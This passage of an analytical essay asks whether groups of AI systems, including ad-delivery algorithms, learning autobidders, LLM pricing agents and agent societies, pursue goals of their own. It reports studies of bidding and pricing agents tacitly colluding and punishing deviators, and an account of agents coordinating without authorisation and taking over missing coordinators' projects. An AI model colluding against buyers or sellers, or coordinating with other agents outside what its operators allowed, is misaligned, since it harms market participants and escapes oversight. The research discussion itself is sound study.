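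*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) gives the measure that the system has to reduce:

variance = ½ × the sum, over groups, of the gap between the group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the impressions

If women are 50% of the eligible audience but get 40% of the impressions, each sex's share of impressions differs from its share of the audience by 10 percentage points, so the variance is 10%. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, Meta must keep the variance below 10% by sex for 91.7% of ads and by race for 81%.

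Meta's own paper, *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), reports that the system significantly reduced the variance in simulations and live tests. Meta first used it for US housing ads and later extended it to job and credit ads.

Unlike the original skew, the correction passes the substitution test, because the system can reach the same ratio in two ways. If shops start paying more to reach women, the system can raise the ad's bids for women again, or show the ad to fewer men if the budget is too small for that. It chooses between the two using a signal that could be wrong, because it relies on estimates of people's race.

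However, the system pursues the ratio, not women's access to housing. The outside evaluation found that it reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget bought less exposure. The researchers also objected that the settlement counts impressions rather than people, so showing an ad twice to one woman counts as much as showing it once each to two women.

The auction got a goal for its audience only when a company added a component that measures the audience and corrects it. Meta's component didn't cover education ads, so nothing corrected the skew in who saw them. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) found that ads for for-profit colleges reached a larger share of Black users than ads for public universities did.

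### Bidders that learn to keep prices low

In tacit collusion, competitors keep prices in their own favour without an agreement. This looks more like a group goal than a skewed audience does, because everyone in the group gains. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) produced something like it with very simple software in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*.

In their simulations, two bidders compete a million times for an item worth 1 to each of them. They can bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Each uses Q-learning, a method of trial and error that keeps a score for every possible bid, estimating the profit it will bring now and later. The bidder usually makes the bid with the highest score and occasionally tries another at random. It then updates the score of the bid it made:

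new score = 0.95 × old score + 0.05 × (profit + 0.99 × best current score)

The bidders' only record of past auctions is these scores, so they can't follow a strategy such as "bid high if the other bidder bid high last time".

Across 1,000 runs, both bidders in second-price auctions always ended up bidding 0.95, and the seller received the same amount. In first-price auctions, the seller received 0.24 on average.

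Low bids do return after a deviation in the first-price auction, though nobody enforces them. A typical cycle goes like this:

1. Both bid 0.30. Each wins half the time, for an average profit of 0.35 per auction.
2. One bidder happens to try 0.35, wins every time and makes 0.65, so it stays there.
3. The other now earns nothing at 0.30. It tries various bids until it too settles on 0.35.
4. Each again wins half the time, but the average profit is now 0.325. The score for 0.30 still reflects the better days, so they try it again. With some luck they do so at about the same time, and the low bids are back.

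In a second-price auction, a bidder that has jumped to 0.95 pays only what its rival bid, so it gains nothing by lowering its bid. Banchio and Skrzypacz checked this by starting both bidders at 0.40 and making them experiment a lot. Under the first-price rule the bids varied but stayed low, whereas under the second-price rule they climbed to the competitive level. In a longer run of 100 million first-price auctions, bidders that never stopped experimenting kept moving among several low bids.

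Bidders can recover in this way without aiming at low prices. At 0.05 each would make an average profit of 0.475, compared with 0.38 at 0.24, but the pair rarely reaches 0.05. This is because bids are close to random in the early rounds, so a bid of 0.05 wins only about 5% of the time and gets a poor score. When the researchers added useless bids below zero, the early success rate of 0.05 rose to almost 30%, and the bidders settled on it more often. The final price therefore depends heavily on how often each bid happens to win in the first few rounds.

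### What bidders find out

The substitution test needs something that blocks the usual route to low prices, and Banchio and Skrzypacz found that telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won does this. Google began sharing this figure when it switched its exchange to first-price auctions. A bidder that has it can work out what every possible bid would have earned and update all its scores at once. When 0.30 starts to lose to 0.35 in step 2 of the cycle, its score therefore collapses for both bidders. They no longer have a reason to go back to it, and in the simulations their bids rose nearly to the competitive level.

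The two bidders did not find another way to keep prices low. One way is to take turns winning at low prices, which, according to game theory, can work when bidders see only who won. But bidders without memory can't take turns, so this failure resembles the prisoner's. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that bidders able to remember recent bids might use that information to collude.

Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Bidding and Collusion in Online Advertising*, simulated bidders with memory in auctions for search ads. Up to five advertisers with different valuations compete for several slots on a page. In the most common format, each winner pays the next highest bid for every click.

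Advertisers in these auctions normally bid less than a click is worth to them. Suppose the top slot gets 20 clicks and the second gets 10, and an advertiser values a click at 4. If the next bid down is 2.30, the advertiser pays that much per click for the second slot and makes a profit of 10 × (4 − 2.30) = 17. The top slot would bring the same profit at a price of 3.15, since 20 × (4 − 3.15) = 17, so the advertiser bids 3.15 in the standard equilibrium. Decarolis and colleagues found that most of their learning bidders bid below such benchmarks, and that the seller earned less than in equilibrium whenever the bidders had fairly accurate information.

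More information made the seller worse off in these auctions, the opposite of what Banchio and Skrzypacz found. The results are compatible because the two studies gave bidders different information. Banchio and Skrzypacz gave forgetful bidders the rival's last bid, which removed their incentive to return to a lower price. Decarolis and colleagues gave bidders better information about the auction's rules and better starting estimates, which they used to pay less for what they won.

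A platform may deliberately influence a price that no bidder chose. Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues report in another version of their study that revenue is substantially and persistently higher when the algorithms have less detailed data, which gives platforms a motive to obscure the data. Decarolis, Pellegrinetti and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Competition and Informational Advantage in Digital Markets*, add that platforms prefer selling a bidding service to selling the data.

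Low prices don't prove collusion. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2023, revised March 2026) compared several kinds of bidding software in one set of simulations. Bidders that were only pacing a budget also bid low, and their results looked like collusion. Which auction format earned more depended on the software. First-price auctions earned less than second-price auctions with contextual bandits, which are learners that take account of the details of each auction, but more with budget pacing. The format hardly mattered with the simplest Q-learners, so the gap that Banchio and Skrzypacz found may not be general. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* shows that bidders' return targets alone can make first-price revenue lower in equilibrium.

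Rawat deliberately leaves open why the bids are low. An algorithm that explores too little, one that saves its budget and one that punishes rivals can all produce the same revenue. The difference may not matter to an auction designer, but only the algorithm that punishes rivals could be defending a price.

### Bidders built on language models

Language models already know a good deal about markets, so they don't need a million auctions to learn that competition lowers profits. Fish and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), had them set prices for competing firms and bid in first-price auctions. In the auctions, two bidders valued the item equally and were told after each round the lowest bid that would have won. The same information had made the Q-learners compete, but Fish and colleagues report that their findings about collusion extend to these auctions.

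The wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices in the pricing experiments. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) found higher prices when the instructions stressed long-run profit than when they pointed out that a lower price sells more. Neither version told the agents to collude.

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), bidders lowered their bids together until they reached an outcome close to the best for both. But the experimenters had given them "a low-bid cooperation state" as the goal and told them to punish a rival that exploited them, so the outcome is a poor example of a goal nobody chose.

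High prices survive some changes and not others:

- **New markets.** In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), agents whose instructions had been tuned for profit kept colluding in markets they had not met before, though these resembled the ones used for tuning.
- **Different partners.** *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two equally patient agents kept prices high, and that making them different usually weakened this. A difference in size could have the opposite effect, because the smaller model followed the larger one's price.
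- **Messages.** Language models acting as sellers colluded more when they could write to each other, according to *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025).

Unlike these tests, *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) forced an agent to deviate from the group's pattern of bidding, using AI agents that bid on behalf of power generators. In two scenarios with low demand, the other agents cut their own bids for a while, which made the deviation less profitable, and then returned towards their earlier bids, though in one of these scenarios an agent hardly reacted. In a third scenario, with higher demand, no agent retaliated effectively and the deviating agent kept its gain.

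*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that earlier work on language models only inferred punishment, either from correlations between prices or from what the agents wrote. It proposes forcing one agent to deviate for a single round, for example by cutting its price by 10%, and comparing the rival's response with that of a rival that doesn't punish. This is a much better method, because two agents can hold the same high price out of habit even if neither would punish the other for undercutting it.

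Even real punishment wouldn't settle whose goal the price is, because each agent may defend it purely for its own later profit. By contrast, if a regulator started watching the prices of a cement cartel whose managers meet, the firms might stop fixing prices and find a new way to make a joint profit, such as dividing up the customers so that one firm takes the north and another the south. Some firms might even accept a worse deal to keep the cartel going.

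An experiment of this sort on bidding software would block low bids with a high minimum price, or tell each bidder the lowest winning bid, and then check whether the bidders begin to take turns or avoid each other's favourite impressions. It would also have to check whether they keep doing this when it is no longer profitable for each of them individually. The studies above don't run both checks, and until one does, the simplest reading is that every bidder pursues its own profit and cheap impressions are a means to it.

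### Groups of language-model agents

Language-model agents, unlike autobidders, can talk to each other about what they are doing. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, consider whether groups of such agents might become agents in their own right. They call a behaviour emergent if a group shows it but none of its members does when viewed alone.

An emergent capability is something that only the group can do. For example, one program might plan research, another predict the properties of molecules and a third work out how to make them. Together they could design a dangerous chemical that none of them could design alone. An emergent goal helps to predict the group's behaviour but can't reasonably be attributed to any single member. For example, the goal of building a mound predicts a termite colony's behaviour very well, though it isn't plausible that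 a single termite has that goal. A group can have an emergent goal even if it is bad at achieving it.

Hammond and colleagues take this idea of a goal from Dennett, so it has the weakness discussed earlier, that a prediction may succeed for the wrong reason. Their example is a set of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot is designed only to increase engagement or filter out unwanted posts, yet together they might shift users' political views. If the network banned political posts and the bots' choices of jokes and sports stories then began to push opinion in the same direction, the shift would look like a goal of the group. If users simply spent their time on celebrity gossip instead, the earlier shift would have been a by-product of increasing engagement.

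In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, though they did know of simpler cases, such as small robots modelled on termites that build structures without a central controller.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, looked for collective intelligence on MoltBook, a social network with over two million AI agents. Their own agents, disguised as ordinary members, posted tasks and left the others to respond. The hardest tasks were difficult exam questions, the next hardest required agents to combine facts from several contributors, and the easiest required little more than counting in turn.

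The society did badly at all three. Its answers to the exam questions were far less accurate than those of single leading models. Most posts that called for combining facts got no reply, but the agents that did reply often combined the facts correctly, so the main problem was low participation rather than lack of ability. Even the counting tasks mostly went unanswered.

This is good evidence that many agents don't become a capable group just by sharing a website. It is weaker evidence about goals, because Li and colleagues tested what the society could do, not which outcomes it tended towards. MoltBook's members also had no common task and no reason to answer a stranger's post, and a crowd in a railway station might do no better at counting in turn under those conditions.

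### Whether a group that organised itself was an agent

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately coordinated without authorisation. Press reports soon called the group a swarm, an organised collective and a hive mind. In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) thinks such names are partly storytelling, since people find thousands of small exchanges easier to follow as a story with a single protagonist. But he doesn't think the reporters invented the group, which he describes as "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation".

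Grinbaum argues for the second half on the grounds that the group-level order the agents produced came to influence them in turn. They developed conventions and roles through ordinary messages. Later agents found these already in place and treated them as reasons for acting, and some accepted setbacks to their own tasks for the sake of the group. Grinbaum notes, as points against full agency, that the group had a changing membership, no single procedure for making decisions and no way to be held responsible. List and Pettit would presumably reject full agency because the group lacked a single decision procedure.

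Grinbaum compares the group's autonomy to that of queues and markets, which exist only through what individuals do but still constrain them. An ad auction has this kind of autonomy, because bidders jointly produce the prices each of them has to pay. But an autobidder responds to a price only as a cost. Grinbaum describes some of these agents as, roughly, receiving a request, hesitating and then complying, which an autobidder can't do in response to the market. His case for a higher-level order is therefore considerably stronger for the agents than it would be for an auction. But it depends on what the agents wrote about their own reasons, which may not be what caused their behaviour, and on exchanges that other AI systems helped select from a very large record.

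The group also came close to passing the substitution test, since other agents took over the projects and assignments of coordinators who disappeared. But no experimenter had removed those coordinators, and there is a simpler explanation. If the agents had similar tasks, each might have continued a project because it served its own task, just as several strangers might push a stalled car off a road they all need to use. An experimenter could test this in a closed system by giving the agents unrelated tasks once a joint project was under way, then removing whoever was coordinating it. If the rest returned to their own work, the project had only been a means to their separate goals. If they found a new coordinator and continued even when it set back their own work, the goal would be much harder to attribute to any one of them.
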